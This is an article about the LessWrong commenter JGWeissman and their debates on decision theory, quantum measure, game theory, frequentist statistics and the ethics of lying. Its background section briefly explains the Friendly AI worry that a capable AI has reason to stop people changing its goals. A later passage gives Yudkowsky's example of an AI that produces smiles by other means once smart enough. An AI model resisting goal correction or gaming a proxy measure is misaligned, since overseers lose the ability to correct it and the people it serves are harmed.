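# JGWeissman's LessWrong arguments on decision theory, probability and Friendly AI

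## Who JGWeissman was on LessWrong and what the forum was debating

JGWeissman is the username of a frequent commenter and occasional essayist on LessWrong, an online forum about how people reason and how they might reason better. In its early years the forum was also one of the few places where people argued in public about the dangers of very capable artificial intelligence, and JGWeissman took part in discussions of both subjects. They wrote mostly comments, many only two or three sentences long, on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose), probability, practical reasoning and the value of certain AI research. Their opponents often replied, so both sides of many exchanges survive.

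LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog whose main contributors from November 2006 were the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. According to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Yudkowsky used his posts from the blog to seed a new community site in early March 2009. He meant it for people who had liked those posts, known as the Sequences, and wanted discussion inspired by them, according to LessWrong's guide for new users. Readers vote on posts, and anyone can reply to anyone. Threads get long, and Scott Alexander's "The noncentral fallacy", from August 2012, has 1,769 comments in LessWrong's archive.

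Yudkowsky also worked at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2000 that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It appears in older comments as SI or SIAI. It relied on donations, and the forum's members argued about whether it deserved them, especially after Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell posted a long criticism of it on LessWrong in 2012.

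The institute's subject was Friendly AI, its term for a highly capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. The worry is that a machine much better than people at reaching its goals will reach them, whatever they are, and that most goals a programmer could write down leave out something people care about. Correcting the goals later may not be possible, because a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. On this view, the goals must be right before the machine is powerful. LessWrong discouraged talk of Friendly AI in its first months so that the site wouldn't become only about that, but the restraint didn't last.

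The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) grew out of the same circle and taught rationality in person at multi-day workshops. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, announced CFAR's website on 3 July 2012 in a LessWrong post under his username, lukeprog.

### The account and its posts

By July 2011 JGWeissman was posting notices for a weekly meetup in Irvine, California. In *Meetup : Irvine Meetup Wednesday July 27*, JGWeissman told newcomers to look for a sign with "naive neural classifiers for bleggs and rubes", a joke about Yudkowsky's writing on how the mind sorts blue eggs from red cubes. In September the group joined a meeting of the Orange County Atheists. JGWeissman also posted a notice, on another member's behalf, for a first meetup in Canberra that November.

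Two cryonics appeals followed in August 2012. *How to get cryocrastinators to actually sign up for cryonics*, online by the 19th, described a way to get willing people to start the paperwork. The other, on the 25th, announced a donation fund for Kim Suozzi, a young woman with terminal brain cancer who wanted to be cryopreserved.

The account's list of posts on LessWrong includes an essay about the forum's purpose, between the Canberra notice and the cryonics appeals. The list runs from newest to oldest, so the essay was most likely written between November 2011 and August 2012. It opens with the claim that Less Wrong was created to produce rationalists, so that many causes could benefit from their efforts. On this view, a pleasant place to talk about rationality is not enough, and members should use what they learn there "to really make ourselves stronger".

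Yudkowsky had the idea before JGWeissman did. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, an essay that Read the Sequences reprints, he writes that a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the forum is that many causes benefit when rationality spreads, because seeing the case for them takes slightly more rationality than usual. His examples include atheism and marijuana legalization. The institute was the extreme case, and he writes that he turned to creating rationalists after years of getting bogged down. JGWeissman's version focuses on the members rather than the causes. If the forum exists to change what people do, a member who has read everything but acts no differently has failed by the forum's standard, however good their comments are. The meetups and the sign-up drive look like attempts to meet that standard.

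It was less clear that the "many causes" existed. LessWrong probably had one main cause, since members needed a thread, *What other causes are relevant to LessWrong?*, to find others. Their suggestions included FIRST, Dean Kamen's organisation, which had about $33 million in operating expenses, and "competitive government", meaning Patri Friedman's plan for settlements at sea and Paul Romer's for charter cities.

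Most of the record consists of comments. The page *All of JGWeissman's Comments + Replies* ranges from quantum physics and game theory to life insurance, sleep schedules, forum moderation and the plot of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The comments are undated, but several mention MIRI, a name adopted in 2013, so the account, which was active by mid-2011, was still in use in 2013 or later. JGWeissman's manner is dry, as in the reply "A good way to find out would be to try reading it" to somebody who asked whether they could manage E. T. Jaynes's probability textbook knowing only basic set theory.

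JGWeissman defended both organisations, but may not have been as close to them as this suggests. The firmest evidence of their ties is in *How to get cryocrastinators to actually sign up for cryonics*, where JGWeissman reports being at a party at the end of CFAR's July minicamp, among people from what they call the "LW/SIAI/CFAR community". They also report having earlier run a seminar for minicampers at an "unconference", a programme that the people attending make up themselves. It is unclear from the post whether they had come as a participant, a volunteer or a guest.

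JGWeissman's comments on CFAR's finances also suggest a well-informed supporter rather than an employee. When another member suggested letting the market decide whether CFAR's services were worth their price, JGWeissman answered, "I think that CFAR's workshops are self funding", and added that donations paid for scholarships and for SPARC, a programme for mathematically gifted children. An employee probably wouldn't have needed the "I think". Someone writing as "we" on CFAR's behalf confirmed this account and said that the workshops also subsidised part of its other work. Elsewhere, JGWeissman noted that CFAR offered refunds to participants who decided afterwards that the workshop hadn't been worth the fee. JGWeissman doesn't claim a job or title at CFAR or the institute in any of these comments.

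### Why people worried about AI argued about decision theory

Between 23 and 28 August 2012, in the days around the Suozzi appeal, members of LessWrong, a self-improvement forum, also posted "What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?", a new part of a series called "Decision Theories", and "A model of UDT with a concrete prior over logical statements". The last of these got 62 points, compared with 13 for the appeal.

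The reason was Friendly AI. People can get by on habit and good sense without a theory of choice, but the institute pictured an AI as a program with explicit goals and beliefs, and somebody would have to write the rule that turns those into actions. A rule that works in everyday cases but fails in odd ones is dangerous in a powerful machine that will meet odd cases.

Some of the odd cases are also less odd for programs than for people. Anyone who has a program's code can run a second copy to see what it will do, which nobody can do with a person, so an AI would routinely have to deal with accurate predictors and duplicates of itself. An AI able to rewrite its own code might also replace its decision rule with one it expects to work better, and then even designers who had chosen the first rule carefully would not know which rule it would end up with. Much of this assumes an AI built around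 an explicit rule. The systems that companies have built since then learn their behaviour in training, and nobody writes a decision theory into them, but the point about copies and predictors still applies to them.

### Newcomb's problem

Most of these arguments involve a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You are presented with two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. The contents are now fixed.

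| Your choice | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose you treat your own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Let *p* be the probability that it forecast correctly, the same whichever way you choose. The expected value of an option is each possible payoff times its probability, added up:

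- one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *p* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which simplifies to *p* > 0.5005. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. At 50.05%, both are $500,500.

So the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold is that low because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time.

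The case for taking both boxes doesn't depend on *p*. The money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and nothing you do now can change that. If the box is full, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is empty, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. You are $1,000 better off either way, so a friend who could see into the opaque box would urge you to take both whether it was full or empty. One-boxers answer that people who reason like this get $1,000 while one-boxers get rich. Two-boxers reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that rational people are not to blame for that. Both arguments look valid, and philosophers have been divided over them ever since.

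### Four rules for choosing

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. A CDT agent takes both boxes. Its choice can't affect yesterday's prediction, so it holds the probability that the box is full constant while comparing the options, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more at every value of that probability. But if a CDT agent could turn itself into a committed one-boxer before the predictor looks, it would do so, because the change would cause the box to be full. CDT thus recommends becoming an agent that disobeys CDT, and this instability bothered people thinking about self-modifying AI.

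*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Learning that you had taken one box would be excellent news about its contents, so EDT uses *p* in its calculation and recommends one-boxing. EDT runs into trouble when an act is correlated with an outcome but has no influence on it. Imagine that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Learning that you smoke would then be bad news, so on the standard reading EDT recommends abstaining, although abstaining would change neither your genes nor your risk. Defenders of EDT reply that once you have noticed your own craving, smoking gives you no further evidence about the gene. CDT recommends smoking, and most people think that is correct.

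*Timeless decision theory* (TDT), Yudkowsky's proposal, tries to get both cases right. You choose as though you set the output of the computation that you and any accurate predictor of you both run. Two calculators working out 7 × 8 can't disagree, even though neither affects the other, because the same fact of arithmetic fixes both displays. Your choice and an accurate prediction of it are linked in the same way, since the predictor worked out yesterday what your reasoning would produce today. If the output is "one box", the opaque box holds a million, so TDT one-boxes, with no signal travelling backwards in time. The gene for smoking doesn't run a copy of your reasoning, so in that case TDT gives the same answer as CDT.

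It would do the same against a predictor that only read some gene of yours, unknown to you, and was right 60% of the time. EDT would still one-box there, because the expected payoff is $600,000 for taking one box and $401,000 for taking both. The weak point of TDT is the phrase "as though". Your computation has only one output, and TDT requires a way to reason about what would follow if it had a different one, which is rather like asking what would follow if 7 × 8 were 57. Nobody on the forum had a settled account of how to do this.

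*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is Wei Dai's related rule of choosing the policy that looks best before you take your own observations into account. It also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. It differs from TDT in a case forum members called counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. CDT, EDT and TDT (at least as Yudkowsky first set it out) take tails as given and recommend refusing. UDT compares the policies as they stood before the toss, when paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of zero. It therefore recommends paying the $100, even though you already know the coin landed tails and will get nothing in return.

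## What a decision controls: the arguments on timeless decision theory

TDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because your choice and an accurate prediction of it come from the same computation. In two threads that weren't about Newcomb's problem itself, JGWeissman argued about the harder question of how far that kind of control reaches. Some copies of the early Newcomb threads omit the commenters' names, so it is hard to tell which remarks from 2009 to 2012, if any, are JGWeissman's.

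### A universe that gains measure

On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Branches have different weights, called their measure. You can calculate what a choice is worth by multiplying the value of each outcome by the measure of its branch and adding up the results, much as you would with probabilities.

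In *Another problem with quantum measure*, online by 18 November 2013, Stuart Armstrong imagined that the measure of our universe grows by 50% a day. He said this physics wasn't serious, and explained it by supposing that countless other universes are jumping between random states. Occasionally one lands in exactly the state ours is in, evolves as ours does from then on, and so adds to our measure. Nobody inside would notice the growth. But anyone who weights outcomes by measure, without ever scaling the total back to one, would have to keep putting off pleasures, because a treat in thirty days would count about 190,000 times as much as the same treat today.

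JGWeissman objected that random jumps would also land in neighbouring states, including the ones your other options lead to. Both futures would then gain measure whatever you did, so JGWeissman argued that you should decide by "the amount of measure you actually affect". In their example, a person with measure M chooses between option A, which gives 4 units of value per unit of measure now, and option B, which gives 3 later. By then, random jumps have added 10M to each of the two resulting worlds.

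- Choosing A yields 4 × M now and 3 × 10M later in B's world, which is 34M.
- Choosing B yields 3 × (M + 10M), which is 33M.

The newcomers to A's world add nothing because they arrive after the treat is over. A wins by M, as it would if there were no newcomers and the comparison were 4M against 3M. The size of the addition doesn't matter because it appears in both sums.

Armstrong counted 4M for A and 33M for B. In his model, a branch's measure grows in proportion to its current size, so a branch with measure M might have 2M a day later. If you decide on A, almost all your measure goes into A's world. B's world then exists only through rare quantum accidents, so its measure stays tiny even after it grows. If measure grows by a factor *g* before the later treat, A is worth 4M and B is worth 3*g*M, so waiting is better once *g* exceeds 4/3. At a growth rate of 50% a day, that takes about 17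 hours.

Both sums are correct on their own assumptions. Armstrong's story about random jumps supports JGWeissman's sum, because a universe jumping at random has no tendency to land where you have already put your measure. Random jumps would also add roughly the same amount each day, rather than half of a growing total. But Armstrong could drop the story and keep the growth rule, and JGWeissman's example doesn't work against the rule. JGWeissman was wrong to say that the example already showed "a proportional increase in measure between two times", because if you choose A, B's world goes from nothing to 10M, which no rate of growth can produce.

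JGWeissman also considered the case where the extra measure does follow your decision. They argued that a process could add measure to the world you chose only by reproducing the reasoning that made you choose it. Such a process would contain the same conscious people, so it would count as more of you from the start. This draws on Yudkowsky's case against philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically just like us but have no experiences. The extra 10M would then be present when you chose, and A would win by a larger margin.

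| Where the extra 10M goes | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| To both worlds, whatever you choose | 34M | 33M |
| To the chosen world only, after the choice | 4M | 33M |
| To copies of you that make the choice too | 44M | 33M |

Armstrong replied that nothing in his model selects a world: "Every Everett branch is getting its measure multiplied". This seems right. A rule that multiplies every branch doesn't need a copy of your reasoning, just as a bank that pays 10% on all its accounts doesn't need to know why you saved. So JGWeissman showed that random arrivals give you no reason to postpone pleasures, but not that the growth rule is incoherent.

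Another commenter made the better objection that the total amount of measure is arbitrary, and physicists normally set it to 1, so doubling all of it changes nothing. Armstrong answered that our universe would be gaining measure relative to everything else. But then the growth has to stop once our universe has all the measure. The commenter argued that an infinite supply wouldn't help, since it would fill universes like ours at an infinite rate.

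In his last question, Armstrong asked whether JGWeissman also rejected *False vacuum: the universe playing quantum suicide*, a post about a universe whose measure keeps shrinking. Armstrong called this the same problem in reverse. The thread has no reply from JGWeissman. It was a good question, because steady decay removes a fraction of every branch, and the point about newcomers arriving in both worlds has no counterpart there.

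### Control in a deterministic world

Before that, the two had argued about whether a decision directs measure at all. Armstrong imagined choosing between ice cream now and chocolate later. He argued that an observer who knew your brain completely could predict your choice, so from the universe's point of view you aren't shifting measure from one place to another. JGWeissman replied, "The logical structure of my decision still controls what world gets the measure", and quoted Yudkowsky.

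The quotation came from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Control* (2008), an essay on how anyone can control a future that physics has already determined. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why the present helps determine the future even if the past fixes it. Causes in physics act on their immediate neighbourhood, so the past affects the future only through the present. And nobody can calculate the future from the past without also calculating something that looks exactly like the present, including you and your deliberation. Your decision is a step in determining the future, and if you had decided differently, the future would be different.

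A committed two-boxer could accept all of this, because the essay defends only ordinary control, in which your decision affects what comes after it. TDT also needs something like control over a prediction already made. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky called this "controlling the logical output" of a computation. JGWeissman was using this stronger idea when they treated whatever adds the measure as a Newcomb predictor, which has to run your reasoning to follow your choice.

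But logical control doesn't help JGWeissman much here. Armstrong agreed that a person deciding from the inside should reason "as if" their decision settles which world exists, and hence which world gets the extra measure. If so, and if measure grows in proportion, your decision also controls where the growth happens, and you should wait for the chocolate. JGWeissman can avoid this conclusion only by claiming that the growth involves copies of you, and Armstrong's rule involves no copies.

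### A game with three moves

The second exchange came later, since it appears above the first in JGWeissman's comments, which are listed newest first. It is about a game that someone posted on LessWrong, claiming it has no solution. Player 1 picks A, B or C. If player 1 picks A, the game ends. Otherwise player 2 learns only that player 1 didn't pick A, then picks X or Y. They play once, can't communicate, and each cares only about their own payoff. Both are rational, and both know this. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

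| | Player 1 picks A | Player 1 picks B | Player 1 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2 picks X | 3, 0 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 2 picks Y | 3, 0 | 2, 2 | 6, 0 |

The obvious argument is that player 1 will never pick B, because A always has a higher payoff. So if player 2 gets to move, player 1 must have picked C, and player 2 should pick X. Player 1 foresees this and picks A. But this argument also implies that player 1 would never pick C, and if player 2 is asked to move, player 2 knows that player 1 has picked either B or C. Player 2 has no obvious reason to keep believing the proof against B while giving up the proof against C.

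JGWeissman gave what they called the classical answer, which avoids that step. Without A, player 1 would pick B with some probability *b* and C otherwise. Player 2 would then expect 1 − *b* from X and 2*b* from Y, which are equal when *b* is 1/3. If player 2 picks Y with probability *y*, player 1 gets 2 from B and expects 6*y* from C, which are equal when *y* is 1/3. Player 1 expects 2 in this equilibrium but gets 3 from A, so player 1 picks A and player 2 gets nothing.

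Both players could do better. In JGWeissman's example, player 1 picks C and player 2 picks X a third of the time and Y two-thirds of the time, so player 1 expects a payoff of 4 and player 2 expects 1/3. Only player 2 is tempted to deviate, since always picking X against C would give it a payoff of 1. But if player 2 picks Y less than half the time, player 1 does better with A, and player 2 gets 0 again.

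Yudkowsky suggested that player 1 pick B or C with equal probability and player 2 pick Y. Player 1 again expects 4, but player 2 expects 1, three times as much as in JGWeissman's version. Now player 1 is the one tempted to deviate, because secretly picking C every time would bring 6. Player 2 has no reason to switch to X, which would bring only 1/2.

No plan that gives both players more than (3, 0) is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. JGWeissman asked whether two players using TDT or UDT would still find one of these plans, and which one. The commenter Joshua_Blaine guessed that they might split the gain over the classical result equally, but hadn't worked out the resulting payoffs. If nothing is wasted, the players get 4 and 1, which is Yudkowsky's proposal. JGWeissman admitted that it wasn't clear how ideally rational players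 would settle on one plan, but held that "they should choose one of them".

### The quarrel over the subgame

James_Miller, a self-described game theorist, objected to the classical derivation. You can analyse part of a game by itself only if it is a *subgame*, which has to start at a point where the player about to move knows exactly what has happened so far. Player 2 never knows whether player 1 picked B or C. JGWeissman answered that the subgame starts earlier, at point S, where player 1 has rejected A and must choose between B and C. Player 1 knows at S what has happened so far, so the subgame meets the definition.

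James_Miller was right that in the game as posted, Player 1 makes one choice among three options and there is no point S. JGWeissman had redrawn it as two choices, first whether to take A and then, if not, whether to take B or C. This doesn't change what either player can do, know or earn, so a theory of rational play probably shouldn't give different answers for the two drawings.

Game theorists deal with this using the concept of a *proper equilibrium*, in which players sometimes make mistakes, but make those that lose them more far less often than those that lose them less. According to *Perfect and Proper Equilibria* (1996), Eric van Damme proved in 1984 that proper equilibria satisfy a version of the usual test for sequential play in every game tree with the same table of strategies and payoffs. In this game's only proper equilibrium, player 1 intends A and player 2 would pick Y with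 probability 1/3, which are JGWeissman's numbers. If player 2 picked Y more often than that, player 1 would lose less by mistakenly playing C than B, so player 2 would assume C and switch to X. If player 2 picked Y less often, player 1 would lose less by playing B, so player 2 would assume B and switch to Y. A commenter who worked this out said at first that JGWeissman had the right idea and the wrong terminology, but later decided that proper equilibrium didn't make sense for this game.

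The disagreement about what player 2 learns mattered more than the word. James_Miller thought that hearing "not A" was evidence against B, because anyone willing to settle for 2 would have taken the 3. JGWeissman said that player 1 would include B to give player 2 a reason to pick Y, which makes C worth more. James_Miller pointed out that player 2 doesn't see player 1's probabilities. This is a strong reply, because if player 2 can't tell whether player 1 mixes in any B, player 1 may as well leave it out.

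The reply fails if the players can predict each other. Suppose each player submits a computer program that can read the other program's code. Player 1's program could choose B or C with equal probability if Player 2's program will answer with Y, and choose A otherwise. Player 2's program could choose Y against that mixture and X against anything else. Then neither player gains by cheating, and they get 4 and 1. If the programs can't read each other, the players get 3 and 0 again. So JGWeissman's case for B depends on a link between the players that the posted rules don't mention, except perhaps by stating that both are rational and know it.

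### Adding two people's utilities

Another commenter, itaibn0, asked why the players shouldn't choose C and Y, which gives the highest total, 6 + 0. JGWeissman replied that multiplying player 2's payoffs by 100 "shouldn't change anything". A utility function records one agent's preferences, and its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. But after the multiplication, B and Y give 2 + 200, so the choice with the highest total changes even though the players' preferences haven't.

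itaibn0 conceded this and asked a good question in return. How did anyone know that Yudkowsky's plan would survive the same test? It depends on how he arrived at it. "Both players do better than in the Nash equilibrium" is true in any units, so JGWeissman's own standard passes. "Both gain equally" fails, because it compares one player's units with the other's. One rule that does pick a single plan and pass the test is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains. If player 2 picks Y, the gains over (3, 0) are 3 − 4*b* and 2*b*, and their product is largest when *b* is 3/8. The players then expect 4.5 and 0.75. Multiplying player 2's payoffs by 100 multiplies every such product by 100, and the best plan stays the same.

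Tyrrell_McAllister defended adding the two players' utilities, partly in jest. He argued that rationality is one algorithm that doesn't know which player it will run in, so it has to maximise a weighted sum over both. JGWeissman replied with a mock compiler error: "Error: Adding values from different utility functions." The weights in such a sum set an exchange rate between the players, but the game gives no basis for choosing it. JGWeissman went too far in calling the operation meaningless, since someone with separate grounds for comparing two people's welfare can add it up. The objection also doesn't apply to the sums in the argument with Armstrong, which use one person's utility function across several branches.

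### Functional decision theory and its critics

Player 2 moves after player 1 has already turned A down, but JGWeissman thought that player 2 should still care about "logically causing" player 1 not to have picked A. He acknowledged that this goes beyond classical game theory. It probably also goes beyond TDT as Yudkowsky first described it, in which agents take their observations as given. Once player 2 knows that player 1 didn't pick A, there seems to be nothing left to bring about. The idea makes sense in UDT, which evaluates player 2's policy as a whole. It also makes sense in functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results wherever that function is computed.

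Player 2 is in much the same position as someone facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. You can see the million, which is there because the predictor expected you to leave the thousand. FDT recommends doing so. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says the rational choice is to take both boxes, since that guarantees you $1,000 more. He accepts, as two-boxers generally do, that one-boxers end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that one-boxing is rational, because they judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent.

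Schwarz has no objection to binding yourself to one-boxing before the prediction, as a CDT agent would if it could. But that turns your future self into an automaton that no longer decides anything, so the value of binding yourself doesn't show what an unbound person should do. On this view, player 2, who has had no chance to commit, should pick X if they are confident that player 1 picked C. Player 1 will expect that and pick A, which leaves both players worse off than under JGWeissman's plan.

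Part of this dispute is about what "rational" should apply to. Someone writing a program's decision rule is like a person who can still commit in advance, so they could accept everything Schwarz says and still build a one-boxer. The remaining disagreement is about an agent who has made no commitment and is looking at the full box.

Defenders of logical control have responded in different ways to the sense that it is strange. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith remarked that it seems like magic if you can write on whiteboards light-years away through a duplicate who does whatever you do. *Notes on can you control the past*, which is addressed to him, replies that it seems like magic because the situation is framed badly. That reply fits TDT, which doesn't need any influence to travel between you and the duplicate.

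*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* concedes more. It treats the puzzles as cases of "cooperating with your past self", a consideration separate from decision theory, and argues that this makes the same recommendations much easier to accept. This works well for someone who resolved beforehand to take one box, since most people see some point in keeping a resolution, but less well for player 2 in JGWeissman's game, who never resolved anything. A defender would have to argue that player 2 should honour a commitment they would have wanted to make but never made, and Schwarz's distinction between being bound and deciding gives player 2 a reason to refuse.

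## Arguments about probability, betting and acting on one's beliefs

JGWeissman mostly took the probabilities as given in the arguments about measure and the three-move game. In early 2014 he argued with Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who posted as jsteinhardt, about what a forecaster must assume before predicting anything.

Many people on LessWrong favoured Bayesian methods, in which you give each hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, and revise it as evidence comes in. Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014) defended the rival frequentist school, which judges a method by the performance it can guarantee. He admitted that the essay was one-sided. He most wanted people to read his answer to the common complaint that frequentist methods work only if their model is correct or the data are independent draws from a single source.

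### Betting on horses without knowing about horses

Suppose you bet on *T* races. Before each race you see how *n* other people are betting, and afterwards you see how they all did. Your *regret* is how much worse you have done per race, on average, than the person who did best overall. If the best and worst results of a race are never more than $1 apart, there is a strategy that keeps your regret below roughly √((log *n*)/*T*), even though you don't know in advance who will do best.

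The strategy starts by giving every adviser the same weight. You divide your stake according to the weights, and after each race you cut the weights of the advisers who lost money. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a related family of methods as working "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes".

The logarithm is easiest to understand in a simpler case, where every race has two horses and one adviser is always right. You back the horse that most advisers prefer, then drop everyone who was wrong. Each time you lose, you drop at least half of the remaining advisers, so you can lose at most 3 races with 10 advisers and at most 29 with a billion. When nobody is always right, you reduce people's weights instead of dropping them, and the cost is higher but still grows slowly with *n*. Over 1,000 races, the bound is about 5 cents a race with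 10 advisers and only three times that with a billion.

JGWeissman thought this was less impressive than it sounded. They argued that if you assume nothing about the races, you should compare yourself with every possible model, and the number of models is exponential in the number of races, *T*. With two horses in each race, there are 2^*T* possible sets of predictions. The logarithm of 2^*T* is proportional to *T*, so *T* cancels out of the bound, which never shrinks however long you bet.

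You can't learn anything from a complete list of models. Over three races there are eight possible sequences of winners. After two races, two of the eight match the results so far, but they predict different winners for the third.

JGWeissman put the bound at 1 in this case and called that the worst possible average regret. This is slightly too pessimistic, because tossing a coin before every two-horse race gives an expected regret of at most 1/2. But a coin toss doesn't use any data, so JGWeissman's conclusion still holds.

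Steinhardt answered that *n* was "a constant", the number of other people betting. He agreed that you can't hope to keep up with all the "super-people" you could invent, who follow one adviser in one race and a different one in the next, and that you generally need some assumptions about structure to make progress. He admired the bound because it holds when the data are correlated, or perhaps even chosen by an adversary, and when none of the models is true.

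There is plenty of room between a fixed list of advisers and every possible super-person. These are the bounds after 1,000 races:

| What you compare yourself with | Number of models | Bound on regret per race |
|---|---|---|
| The best of 10 advisers | 10 | 5 cents |
| The best of a billion advisers | 10^9 | 14 cents |
| The best way of following 10 advisers, changing at most three times | about 10^12 | 17 cents |
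| The best way of following 10 advisers, changing as often as you like | 10^1000 | $1.52 |

The last bound is useless, because you can't do more than $1 a race worse than anyone. The bound above it is useful, but it depends on assuming that a good adviser usually stays good for a while. JGWeissman had this kind of assumption in mind when they said that the method "just punts the question" of structure to whoever chooses the models.

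### Whether a list of models is a prior

JGWeissman added that choosing the models is much like choosing a prior, but less powerful, because a model is either on the list or off it. They were wrong that it is less powerful, because *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* also describes a version that covers every possible computer program and penalises the longer ones. In versions like this, a model that starts with a share *w* of the total weight has a bound of roughly √((log 1/*w*)/*T*), so including a strange model with a small share barely loosens the bounds for the others.

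But shares of weight that add up to one look much like a prior, which helps JGWeissman's main point. Steinhardt himself noted that if you score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the strategy that achieves the bound is ordinary Bayesian updating. The Bayesian then gets the guarantee too, because a Bayesian's probability for the whole run of data is at least *w* times the probability given by any model with weight *w*. The Bayesian's total score is therefore at most log(1/*w*) below that model's, whatever the data are.

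In their last reply, JGWeissman said that truly adversarial data would give a result that was within the bound "but still uselessly inaccurate". If someone fixes the races so that all ten advisers do no better than chance, the guarantee is only that you will do at most 5 cents a race worse than people who are guessing. Steinhardt had already conceded in the essay that nobody could promise you good bets unless at least one adviser knew something about horses. By the end they disagreed mainly about why the guarantee is worth having. Both used the word "awesome", Steinhardt because the guarantee holds whatever the data are like, and JGWeissman because you know your accuracy will improve if your assumptions about structure are right. Steinhardt did not reply again in the thread.

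Other people objected to the guarantee for different reasons. *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, a reply on Chris Stucchio's site, argued that outwitting an all-knowing opponent is a problem in game theory, so success at it doesn't count in favour of a school of statistics. The boundary between game theory and statistics is less clear than the reply suggests, since Perdomo and Recht treat prediction in general as a game played in rounds.

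Yudkowsky wrote in the thread that Bayesianism was meant as a background theory of knowledge, and that a frequentist method that works should have a Bayesian explanation. He asked how Steinhardt's favourite algorithm would handle an AI that had always produced smiles by making people happy, until it became smart enough to produce them another way. "It makes people happy" and "it makes people smile" would have equally good track records until then. The bound also assumes that no single round can cause a very large loss, which would be false here.

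### What an offer or a statement tells you

People on LessWrong often used bets to test whether somebody meant the probability they had stated. The test works badly if the person offering the bet may know the answer. Some time between the argument with Armstrong in November 2013 and the one with Steinhardt, JGWeissman commented on a dialogue in which A offers B bets on a coin, and suggested that A keep the coin "hidden but ready to inspect". B could then believe that A didn't know how it had landed, so the offer would give B no reason to change their estimate.

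Suppose A offers you $1.10 if a fair coin has landed heads, and you pay $1 if it has landed tails. If A hasn't looked, the bet is worth 5 cents to you on average. But suppose there is a probability *q* that A has looked, in which case A makes the offer only if the coin shows tails. Once you hear the offer, the probability of heads is (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*). That probability must be at least 10/21 for you to break even, so the bet is bad for you if *q* is more than 1/11. You can turn it down and still believe that the coin was fair.

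Hiding the coin doesn't help if A brought a weighted one. Letting B choose heads or tails at the same odds would deal with both problems.

After the exchange with Steinhardt, JGWeissman discussed a case where the speaker does know the answer and wants to help. Your friend is betting on the top card of a pack, and you can tell them a suit. JGWeissman's comment implies that the card is a diamond other than the seven, and that your friend would bet $2 on the seven of diamonds if you said "diamonds" but only $1 on some club if you said "clubs". JGWeissman would say "clubs", and didn't really consider this lying because it conveyed the true message that a $1 bet on a club was better than a $2 bet on the seven.

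This makes sense if your friend understands the code. They still win with the same four cards, one for each suit you might name, and they lose $1 less whenever the card is one of the other twelve diamonds. That saves them about 23 cents a game on average, and nobody is deceived. JGWeissman accepted that saying "clubs" to a friend who would take it literally would be a lie, and would say it anyway.

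The mathematician Scott Garrabrant replied that most people on the forum would probably agree, but that "Never Lie" was a convenient Schelling fence, a line that people can hold because it is easy to see. If your friend knows you never lie, they can believe you without working out your motives. They can't do that if you lie whenever you think it would help them, even if you are right about the cards.

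JGWeissman argued with another member, blacktrance, about whether simplicity can count against a moral theory, such as the rule "never lie". The worry was that "too simple" is a fully general counterargument, meaning you could use it against anything and so learn nothing from it. JGWeissman said that it isn't fully general if you first have to show that the theory is simpler than any adequate theory could be. blacktrance answered that people can say "too simple" about almost any theory they dislike. JGWeissman was right about cases where someone has shown this, but people usually call a theory too simple without showing it.

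### Getting people to act

JGWeissman wanted members to use what they knew about how minds work, including in their dealings with each other. When the commenter Shmi said that anyone who has trouble confronting people makes a poor admin, JGWeissman asked Shmi not to "punish people for openly noticing their weaknesses", and suggested thanking the volunteer and asking whether someone more comfortable with confrontation could help. Shmi apologised, but maintained that a moderator has to be willing to confront problem users. Both points seem right, because people who expect criticism for admitting a weakness will hide it, and the forum still needed someone to confront problem users.

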